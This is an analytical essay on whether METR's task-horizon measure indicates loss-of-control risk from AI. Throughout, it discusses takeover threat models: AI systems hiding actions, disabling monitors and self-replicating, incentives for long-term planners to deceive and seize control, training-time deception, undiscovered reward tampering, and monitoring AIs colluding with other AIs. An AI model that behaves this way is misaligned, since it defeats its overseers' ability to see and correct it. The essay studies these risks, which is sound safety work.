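# Is Task-Horizon Length the Right Measure of Loss-of-Control Risk?

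## What a task horizon measures and what loss of control means

A task horizon is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled human. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, developed the measure. Its staff spun out of another AI safety organisation in 2023. Private philanthropies supply most of its money, and the big AI companies give it free computing credits in exchange for help with testing their models. Wall Street investors study METR's chart of horizons over time, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for the International AI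 Safety Report, a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts.

Loss of control refers to possible events in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Many people who worry about this watch the chart of AI task horizons for warning signs, reasoning that a system able to finish ever longer tasks must be getting closer to escaping the people who run it. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "task horizon" and "loss of control" mean.

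### How METR builds the measure

METR starts from a collection of tasks. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (METR, 2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained and well-specified, with clear success criteria that a program can check.

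METR measures a task's length by paying professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times (for n attempts, multiply the times together and take the nth root), which limits the effect of one very slow worker. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks. The contractors start each task without knowing its context. Somebody who already knew the codebase would usually finish sooner, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long the same work takes a professional in their own job.

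Next the AI attempts the same tasks. METR connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and returns the results, so that it can act as an agent that plans, takes a step, looks at what happened and takes another. Each agent attempts every task six times independently. Reviewers then look for reward hacking, where the agent games the scoring program without doing the work, and correct the scores. The process takes at least a week or two for each model.

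METR pairs the AI's success rate on each task with the time the task takes a human. It then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to these points, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose the fitted curve for some model is

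p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^0.6)

where t is the time a task takes a human, p(t) is the predicted chance that the model succeeds, and h is the 50% horizon. At t = h the fraction is 1/(1 + 1), one half, whatever the exponent. Let h be 8 hours. For the 80% horizon, set p(t) = 0.8. That requires (t/h)^0.6 = 0.25, and raising both sides to the power 1/0.6 gives t/h ≈ 0.099, so t is about 48 minutes. The same curve gives the model a 78% chance on a one-hour task and a 28% chance on a task of 40 hours, a full working week.

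The exponent sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With an exponent of 0.6, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third, and a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. With an exponent of 1, the same model's 80% horizon would be two hours. Two models with identical 50% horizons can therefore differ greatly in the length of task they complete reliably, and a horizon quoted without its success rate is incomplete.

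The method cannot measure horizons at very high success rates. On the invented curve, the 99% horizon is about 14 seconds, but that figure is unreliable because it comes from the assumed shape of the curve, not from observations of 14-second tasks. In a METR note on the measure's limitations, one of the original horizon paper's main authors estimates that measuring a real 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with well under 1% of them broken or mislabelled. The author adds that even the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because only two parameters describe the whole curve. A model that improves on very hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon.

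### Human labour replaced, and not running time

The limitations note describes the task horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. People often take it for the length of time an AI agent can work on its own, but METR's page explicitly rejects this reading. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans, partly because they write code in one go and have less to look up. An agent with an 8-hour horizon might need only a few hours for a task that takes a human 8.

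Conversely, a customer-service chatbot can answer messages around the clock for a year on a model whose horizon is a few minutes, because somebody left it switched on. This matters for loss of control because unattended operation is one of the things people fear, and a model's horizon sets neither a minimum nor a maximum on how long it can run unattended.

The word "serial" in the author's definition also matters. In METR's view, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could work on them in parallel. METR has in mind something more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

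The 50% success rate behind a 2-hour horizon is mostly an average over tasks that suit the model and tasks that do not, rather than its chance of success on each 2-hour task. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent, whose horizon it then estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on around a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon can also be quite different outside METR's fields, and for computer work that depends on vision it is 40 to 100 times shorter.

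### Current values and how far to trust them

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the method in March 2025 and reported that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model succeeds at it. The table below shows how task horizons have grown since GPT-4. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR, and the others come from METR's January 2026 re-estimate. The GPT models and o3 are OpenAI's, and the Claude models are Anthropic's.

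| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

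From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best available model doubled about every seven months. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because of limits in the task suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs both tasks that a model passes and tasks that it fails to bracket its ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR also had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that it put at eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

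METR released an update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Progress is still exponential on work that a program can check, though models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This estimate deserves less trust than a direct measurement because it is extrapolated from a different index.

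METR's own revisions suggest that a single time-horizon estimate is less reliable than the trend. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes when it moved to the January suite, although the model had not changed. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake that affected the published figures again. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, carried the uncertainty in human task times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons changed much more. Including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR's stronger contractors tended to take the harder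 tasks, a possible bias that the reanalysis could not test.

METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for the company's coding agents on its own research tasks. In October 2026 the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These figures roughly suggest that the agents succeed half the time on tasks of around two hours, far below Todd's 30 to 40. At 80% success, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds task lengths of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

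Part of that gap comes from METR's human baseline, which uses the times of skilled people who are new to the task. Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. His benchmark figures are also projections from a general capability index, because METR had not measured these models. Even after a tenfold discount, the gap is still three- or fourfold. A horizon is best read as a score on well-defined, checkable technical tasks, and it probably overstates how well an agent would do on messier ones.

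### What loss of control means

One aim in METR's *Progress Report* (2025) is to develop better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control. METR had published its task-horizon measure eight months earlier, so it evidently thought better predictors were still needed.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where necessary so that it behaves as desired. People can therefore lose control either because they no longer see what the system is doing or because they see it but can't change it.

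The phrase "outside anyone's control" in the definition of loss of control excludes a criminal using an obedient system to attack a hospital, because the criminal controls the system. The current International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also separates these cases, listing cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions, alongside reliability problems. The definition's requirement that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible excludes ordinary accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files before an engineer shuts it down.

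Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active form, the system works against oversight. It might hide what it is doing, switch off a monitor, or start copies of itself on machines its operators do not know about. A rogue deployment is a group of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

In the passive form of loss of control, people hand decisions over to AI systems one at a time, for sensible reasons, until their oversight no longer has any effect. For example, a hospital might let an AI system order its drugs, later let it schedule the staff, and finally lay off the employees who knew how to do either job. The managers would still have the right to overrule the system, but they would no longer know enough to tell when they should. This form borders on what Bengio and colleagues call risks to human autonomy, which they treat separately, among the systemic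 risks.

Active loss of control has three conditions. The system must be capable of undermining oversight. It must have a propensity to do so, which could come from a flaw in its training or from someone's instructions. And its deployment must give it the opportunity, for example through an open internet connection or permissions that nobody reviews. A task horizon is evidence only about capability. A model with a 100-hour horizon might have no propensity to undermine oversight, or might have one but be confined to a sealed test environment.

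The two halves of control determine which capabilities matter. To defeat monitoring, a system needs situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is, where it is running and who is watching, and the ability to act on that knowledge. It must also be able to mislead the people who read its output. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

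To defeat intervention, the system has to keep running when people want it stopped. Useful skills for that include breaking into computer systems, copying itself, obtaining money and computing power, winning people over, and acting faster than its opponents can respond. Skill at AI research also helps, because a system that can build better AI systems could strengthen any of the other skills. So does the ability to plan and carry out a long series of steps, which is the skill closest to what METR measures. Passive loss of control requires hardly any of these skills, only a system useful enough that people come to depend on it and stop checking it.

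Charlotte Stix and colleagues, in their 2025 work for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, distinguish three degrees of loss of control by how severe the harm is and how long it lasts. A deviation departs from what people intended but does limited harm. A bounded loss of control does grave harm but people can still end it, whereas they cannot end a strict loss of control. In the definition above, "extremely costly" corresponds roughly to the bounded degree and "impossible" to the strict one. A deviation falls short of both, unless it goes unnoticed for long enough to grow into something worse.

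## The argument that longer horizons mean more risk

People who watch METR's chart for signs of loss of control rely, usually without spelling it out, on a short argument:

1. Taking control away from people, and keeping it, is a long project.
2. A system that cannot finish long tasks cannot finish that one.
3. Task horizon measures the ability to finish long tasks.
4. So the risk of loss of control grows as horizons grow.

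The argument covers only active loss of control, since people can hand their decisions even to a system with a very short horizon. Within that limit, it has considerable merit. If it is sound, a system with a ten-minute horizon cannot escape human control however badly its training went, and METR's trend line gives some idea of when horizons will be too long to offer that protection. But each step is open to objection.

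### Control as a long project

Most accounts of an AI takeover involve a lot of work. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman mention setting up many companies to earn money, running successful political campaigns in several countries and secretly building laboratories. Keeping control would take further work, because people would keep trying to regain it.

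A long project doesn't have to contain long tasks, though. METR counts only serial labour towards a horizon, and much of the work in such a plan could run in parallel. If founding a company takes a few days, a thousand copies of a system with a horizon of a few days could found a thousand companies. Something would still have to coordinate the copies, but that may be the only part that needs a long horizon. People might do the coordinating by acting on what the systems suggest.

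An AI system might also build up power over a long period without planning to. In the online discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, one commenter imagined a system with only short-term goals that never sets out to disempower anyone. At some point it finds that it has enough resources and power to push people aside, and it does so. Another participant objected that a system able to recognize this advantage would have foreseen it and planned for it. That seems right only if the system gives weight to distant outcomes, and the imagined system does not.

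### Unlikely success and repeated attempts

A model with a short horizon can still sometimes finish a long task, because its chance of success falls only gradually as tasks get longer than those it completes half the time. On the invented curve used earlier, a model with an 8-hour horizon would complete a 10,000-hour task, about five years of one person's work, 1.4% of the time. With a hundred independent attempts, it would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

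Neither of those two numbers is credible. The curve describes tasks that take minutes to hours, and it may not keep its shape at five years. Attempts are not independent either. METR found that GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and repetition does not help with tasks like those. A failed takeover would also alert people, who would make the next attempt harder. Still, the risk depends on the chance that one attempt succeeds, how many attempts systems make, and how much each failure sets them back. A horizon helps estimate only the first of these.

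### Time as a unit of difficulty

METR orders tasks by how long they take people, so the argument depends on time being a reasonable proxy for difficulty. Scholl (2025) doubts this in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Tasks are difficult in different ways. Digging a canal across Mexico with a shovel takes enormous physical effort, while persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine is hard for reasons that have little to do with hours. Taking control from people would surely involve difficulties like those of persuading Putin, and METR's software tasks contain very few of them.

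Scholl also argues that a good measure of agency should help explain why some people achieve more than others, since people are the only capable agents anyone has studied at length. He cannot see how the "time horizon" of Isaac Newton's mind would explain anything about Newton. A commenter replied that this test is too strict. Working memory correlates with general ability in people because it limits them, but it might predict nothing among aliens with vast working memories. So a measure that doesn't explain differences between people could still explain differences between AI systems.

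Another commenter compared METR's trend to scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction errors shrink as developers train it with more data and computing power. Those laws proved useful even though nobody derived them from first principles. Scholl accepts that a crude measure can predict well. For example, scores on Raven's Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns, correlate with much else that people can do. But he thinks METR's tasks are too far removed from the feared abilities. He compares the chart to using Paleolithic canoeing records to forecast the moon landing. Canoes came before rockets, but their dates would be little help in predicting when rockets would follow.

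That objection applies more strongly to estimates of horizon length than to the trend in those estimates. Horizons in other domains also seem to grow exponentially, though at different rates, which gives the trend some support. But this evidence doesn't establish how many hours long a system's horizon must be before it could hold on to power.

### Why a long-term planner might resist control

So far the argument concerns only ability, and a capable system with no tendency to undermine oversight poses little risk of active loss of control. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) gives a reason why skill at long-term planning might lead to that tendency.

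Cohen and colleagues start from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. People control the reward and can withhold it. An agent that plans far enough ahead will take this into account, and it can expect more reward if it stops people from controlling the reward, provided it has the opportunity. In their view, long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control.

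A made-up calculation shows how the length of planning enters. Suppose an agent looks T rounds ahead, and each round can bring one unit of reward. If it cooperates, it expects the reward in a fraction a of the rounds. If it tries to seize control, it earns nothing for k rounds while it tries. With probability s it succeeds and collects the reward in every remaining round, and otherwise it gets nothing. Seizing control pays when

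s(T − k) > aT

which, if s is greater than a, means T > sk/(s − a). With a = 0.9, k = 100 and s = 0.95, the agent must look more than 1,900 rounds ahead before rebellion pays. An agent that looks 500 rounds ahead does better by cooperating. If s is 0.9 or less, rebellion never pays, however far ahead the agent looks. The chance of success matters as much as the length of the plan, and Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, a talk abstract, includes the same condition: agents have the incentive to secure complete control over their reward "if they can confidently do so".

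T is how far ahead the agent's objective reaches, which METR's task horizon does not measure. A coding agent could finish 12-hour tasks even if its training rewarded only the current task, and a crude program with no other skill could optimise an investment over thirty years. Cohen and colleagues worry about agents that have both a long-term objective and planning skill well beyond that of humans, and a growing task horizon is evidence only of the skill.

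They also assume that training on reward produces a system that seeks reward, rather than one with habits that happened to earn it. Researchers disagree about this, and tests may not settle it. Cohen and colleagues think tests of sufficiently capable agents are unlikely to uncover the dangerous tendency. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that a test that gives the agent a real chance to seize control could do irreversible harm, while in a safe imitation the agent may recognise the test and behave well until its release. Cohen and colleagues and Osogami therefore want regulators to restrict long planning or long autonomous action directly.

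Another way to avoid the risk is to build myopic agents, which do not plan far ahead. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* argues that elaborate deception usually takes foresight, so a myopic system seems unable to manage it. It also cites Krueger and colleagues, who showed that rewarding only short-term results does not fully remove the incentive for longer-term and possibly deceptive behaviour. Cohen lists myopia among several possible solutions and warns that all of them appear to make systems less capable. If so, developers who adopt them will fall behind those who do not.

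### People helped by short-horizon systems

Barak and Edelman think little would be lost by limiting AI systems to short-term goals. They agree that systems with long-term goals are the ones to fear, but they doubt that such systems would outperform people. They call a goal short-term when people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or software written to a specification. Long-term goals, such as maximising a company's value over the next decade, take planning on the scale of a takeover, over long periods and among many other agents.

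Barak and Edelman argue that loss of control requires two hypotheses to hold. The first is that a powerful AI with long-term goals exists. The second is that in several key domains *only* AIs with long-term goals are powerful, so anyone who relies on short-term systems falls far behind. They add the second hypothesis because people facing a hostile long-term system would have the best short-term systems to help them, and could use those to secure software against attack and to monitor other AIs. They imagine a firm run entirely by AI competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers, and they expect the all-AI firm to have a small advantage at most.

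Their main reason is that intelligence helps less as plans get longer. In weather forecasting, elaborate models do much better than simple ones a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks at longer ranges until a rule of thumb does as well. They see the same pattern in careers. On Swedish army entrance tests, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much.

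Training is also harder over long horizons, because an agent rewarded only at the end of a task will rarely be rewarded if each step carries some chance of a dead end. With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and they see little reason for long-term goals to emerge from such training.

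Every task in METR's suite has a fixed end that a program can check, so all of them are short-term by Barak and Edelman's definition, however many hours they take. On their view, a system with a 100-hour horizon is a better engineer, and the defenders would be using such systems too. Longer horizons would then strengthen both sides, and METR's chart could not show which side gained more.

### The replies to Barak and Edelman

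Barak and Edelman also posted a version of their argument on LessWrong, a discussion forum. The commenter who replied in the most detail agreed that AI's comparative advantage probably lies in short, well-scoped work, but rejected the claim that short-term training will keep goals short-term, and described two ways it could fail to do so.

One argument starts with tampering. A business trains a coding system on the results of running its code, including the logs and what users report in the first hour. This training favours good code, but it also favours code that fakes the logs or suppresses complaints. Months later, people discover some of the tampering and train the system to avoid it. A system that has stopped tampering now scores well, but so does one that tampers only in ways that nobody will discover later. To do that, the system must plan over months, although its developers only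 wanted good code. The commenter offered a "wild guess" of 40% that tampering becomes a significant problem under roughly the training methods of the time.

The other is deception during training. A system that has acquired a long-term goal has a reason to score well, because training will then leave that goal unchanged. It can therefore look just like a system whose only goal is the score. The commenter estimated about a 25% chance that this becomes a serious problem and resists simple fixes.

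One of the essay's authors answered that businesses would notice tampering and pay to stop it, much as they guard against dishonest employees and false accounts. The author added that for long-term systems to be the only powerful ones, deception would have to arise in nearly every powerful system. The commenter agreed that occasional deception would be much better than that, but doubted that people could tell which systems were deceptive. This affects the balance of power because people would depend on AI systems to contain other AI systems, and the systems they relied on might join the ones they were supposed to contain.

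Barak suggested that a company could train separate systems to write code, test it and evaluate the result, and reward the tester for finding the bugs that the writer is rewarded for avoiding. The commenter expected developers to do something like this, but did not think it would keep systems from learning about the long term. Language models trained only to predict the next word already understand reasonably well how events unfold over long periods.

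Other readers disputed the claim about diminishing returns. They argued that long-range weather forecasts fail because weather varies within fixed bounds and a small early error eventually overwhelms the forecast. Wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries without settling within such bounds, so a better planner might go on gaining. Barak replied that a simple model captures the predictable part of such trends and that the rest is noise. Critics of the argument from the Swedish scores pointed out that companies do not choose executives by test results alone, and that executives need abilities the tests miss.

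The dispute depends on how much an organisation gives up by using only short-term systems. One commenter pointed out that even an advantage worth 50% more computing power might lead nearly everyone to adopt long-term systems. The commenter also warned that developers would build at whatever horizon currently works, so "short-term" could keep getting longer. METR's horizons have grown from minutes to hours since 2022, which fits that warning. Vanishing rewards have not stopped developers so far, but hours of checkable work are still far from the decade-long strategies that Barak and Edelman had in mind.

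### Horizon as a statistical proxy

A defender of the chart can drop the step-by-step argument and make the weaker claim that abilities tend to rise together. A system with a long horizon will then probably be good at the other things that matter for escaping control, whether or not they involve long tasks. Similarly, a child's height is a guide to reading age because taller children are usually older, even though height doesn't help them read.

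There is good evidence that many abilities rise together. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, rank AI models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

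Because the agreement is so high, Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It infers each benchmark's difficulty from the models' results, gives harder benchmarks more weight and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index came out, Epoch AI noted that a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's horizon. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives the same rule for the 80% horizon. As a formula, with E for the index score,

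new horizon = old horizon × 2^((new E − old E)/5)

so ten points mean a fourfold horizon, and the twenty points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 a sixteenfold one.

The index fits METR's results closely, but its predictions for individual models can still be off. According to Epoch AI figures reported by the website Aigazine, the index accounts for 92% of the variation in METR's results and predicted a horizon of about 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's January estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, about twice as long, and the prediction falls just below METR's margin of error. Some of that gap may come from METR's change of task suite. The index can account for 92% of the variation and still make errors this large because horizons differ so much between models. If horizons have a standard deviation of two doublings, the unexplained 8% still leaves a typical error of a factor of about 1.5.

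The relation suggests that METR's horizon reflects more than the particular software tasks it is measured on. It also allows estimates for models that METR has not measured. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* made such estimates for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, using scores on Anthropic's own version of the index that were read off a published plot. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the index and the 50% horizon had both started rising faster, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

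But the evidence for the weaker claim has a gap. Epoch AI chooses benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable and widely used, and none of those criteria selects for skill at evading a monitor or holding out against opponents. It publishes a separate index for hacking, with tests that the general index leaves out. It also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field. The proxy would therefore be misleading for a model with a modest horizon and exceptional hacking skill.

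A further problem is that developers improved nearly all of their models' abilities between 2023 and 2026, so almost any two will correlate across the models of those years, even if a developer could have raised one without the other. It would be more informative to know whether two models with equal horizons differ in their other abilities, and a trend over time cannot show that.

The index and the horizon may also share a bias, since developers can train for the kinds of test both depend on. Naam found that estimates based on the five-point rule were far too long for work at OpenAI and Google. He adds that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A proxy whose error keeps growing is harder to correct than one that is always wrong by the same factor, and it can also mislead people about the trend.

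### Four tests for a risk dimension

A risk dimension is a property of AI systems whose level is supposed to indicate risk. Horizon length is one candidate, and others, such as skill against opponents, come from the objections to it. Four tests help compare them.

A high score on a dimension is not necessary for loss of control if there is a believable route to it on which every system involved scores low. Long horizons are probably not necessary if many short tasks can add up to a takeover, or if people hand over control voluntarily. A dimension that fails this test can still be a useful warning sign, but a low score on it does not prove safety.

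Another dimension is worth measuring separately if a difference in it should change the risk estimate for two systems with the same horizon. If the dimension and horizon always move together, measuring one of them is enough.

Evaluators need to be able to measure any dimension used to judge risk before a disaster happens, with errors smaller than the differences they care about and some assurance that the system is not deliberately underperforming. Horizon length meets these requirements better than most alternatives, at least for technical tasks that METR's suite can cover.

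To give useful warning, the score has to reach a recognisable level early enough for people to act. Scholl reports METR's suggestion that catastrophic harm to society may require a horizon of about one month, or roughly 167 working hours. Todd's highest estimate for the best current models, 40 hours, is about two doublings short of that. At METR's January doubling times of 89 to 131 days, two doublings would take six to nine months, so developers would have that long to agree on safeguards and build them.

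## Well-specified tasks and open-ended goals

A program can check whether each task behind METR's chart is finished, but taking control from people may not be that sort of task. Two jobs that each take a skilled programmer ten hours show the difference. One is "make this test suite pass", where a test suite is a set of small programs that check whether parts of a piece of software give the right results. The other is "make this company's software better".

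A well-specified task, such as getting a program to pass all 40 tests in a suite, has a fixed end state and a way to check whether it has been reached. The programmer can run the suite at any moment, see that 12 tests still fail and pick one to work on. A mistake usually shows up within minutes as a new failure.

Improving the company's software is an open-ended goal. It has no fixed end state, and pursuing it includes deciding what to do next and judging whether each step helped. The programmer might speed up a slow page, remove a confusing menu or call customers to ask what annoys them. It may take a month to find out whether removing the menu helped, and colleagues may still disagree then.

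The ten hours for the test suite also measure how long somebody took to finish the job, whereas the ten hours for the company's software are a time limit, and the programmer could just as easily spend a hundred hours on the same goal. A horizon depends on how long tasks take people, so an open-ended goal can't be placed on METR's scale until somebody defines an end point. Evaluators can instead compare how much an AI and a person improve the software for the same time or money.

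Many tasks fall between well-specified and open-ended. "Make this program run as fast as you can" has no natural end and leaves the method open, but anyone can measure the result by timing the program.

### Why horizon suites favour checkable tasks

METR needs six attempts by each model on 228 tasks, or 1,368 attempts per model. A program can score that many, while people would be slow and would sometimes disagree. METR's original paper is frank about what this costs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, a sharp attack on the chart, quotes its list of five "systematic differences" between METR's tasks and real ones:

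- Automatic scoring restricts the form of the answer, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and leaves less need for value judgments.
- The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other autonomous agents.
- Few tasks noticeably require the agent to make good use of a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake heavily.
- The surroundings mostly stay the same unless the agent changes them.

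In a note on limitations, one of METR's authors adds that most work that takes people months involves collaboration, but none of METR's tasks has the agent going back and forth with a person. The author therefore sees no right answer to whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI can replace an employee who gets normal feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project alone.

Training may widen the gap between models' performance on checkable work and on other work. In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a program decides which attempts earn the reward. The note points out that anything a program can grade can become a training environment. So developers can train most heavily on the same kinds of task that suit a horizon suite. To write gradable tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities at all, METR would have to build more realistic environments than the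 AI companies do, which the author calls hard.

A developer can generate thousands of test suites and mark the results overnight, but it cannot set up thousands of companies and wait to see whether their customers are happier. Newsroom America says that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

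METR's review of Anthropic's internal data offers one sign that the gap could be growing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the real improvement. If progress in judgment hasn't sped up as much, the gap has widened. But a model that has learned to find its own bugs may also get better at noticing a bad plan, and only tests of judgment can show how much such skills carry over.

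### Witkin's case against the chart

METR tried to measure the effect of realism. It rated its tasks, except those that take people less than a minute, on 16 "messiness factors" and compared how models did on the messier and cleaner halves. METR's paper reports that models did much worse on the messier tasks. Witkin adds that no model succeeded on more than 30% of them. He thinks METR should have made this its main result, because messier tasks are closer to what software engineers do.

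The 30% is weaker evidence against the chart than it looks. Success also falls with task length, so if the messier half contained longer tasks, length would explain some of the shortfall. The figure also describes the models of early 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour. And if messiness made every task harder by the same factor, it would lower the whole line on the chart without changing the doubling time. Witkin's conclusion that the chart is almost uninformative about large social effects would require the penalty for messiness to change over time.

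Witkin's complaint about leaked answers is stronger. In METR's original suite, 97 of the 170 tasks came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks that METR took from it. The solutions were public for 11 of those groups, and the tasks themselves were public for another 10. If an answer was in a model's training data, the model may only have to recall it. Well-specified tasks are especially vulnerable to this because they have answers that can leak. METR has since changed its suite, so the exact counts no longer apply.

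Witkin also distrusts the human completion times. METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly from people it found through its staff's professional contacts, and it paid them by the hour, which he says rewards slowness. But METR also paid bonuses for speed. On a task averaging four hours, someone on $75 an hour earned an extra $150 for succeeding and $300 more for being the fastest. Taking an extra hour would earn $75 but risk the $300, so it made financial sense only for people who had little chance of being fastest. The small and unrepresentative sample seems to me the more serious problem.

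Task length may not predict success on other sets of tasks. According to METR's note, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software work, and a model's success rate on it. Price ought to track the hours an engineer needs, and the note's author says he still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

### METR's tests of judgment

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added some tasks that require judgment in AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs. This is a fair example of an open-ended goal, because the designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring, what sort of task would reveal it and how a model might cheat, and no program can score the design. METR's researchers could at least tell whether they would want to use it. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments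 and did worse than people.

None of the designs was good enough for METR's researchers to use, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Newsroom America makes the stronger claim that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The two claims differ because a design can contain a useful idea and still need too much repair. Faisal's version fits better with METR's grades, which rose from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

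The same update put the strongest models' horizons at roughly a working week. Faisal, citing The Information, says models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of that length, and that the length doubles about every 3.6 months. So models that can do a week of checkable work still struggle to design an evaluation that METR would want.

That contrast needs some care because METR's staff design evaluations for a living, and many good programmers would also fall below their bar. Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates and that there are few judgment tasks. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is real progress, but it isn't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

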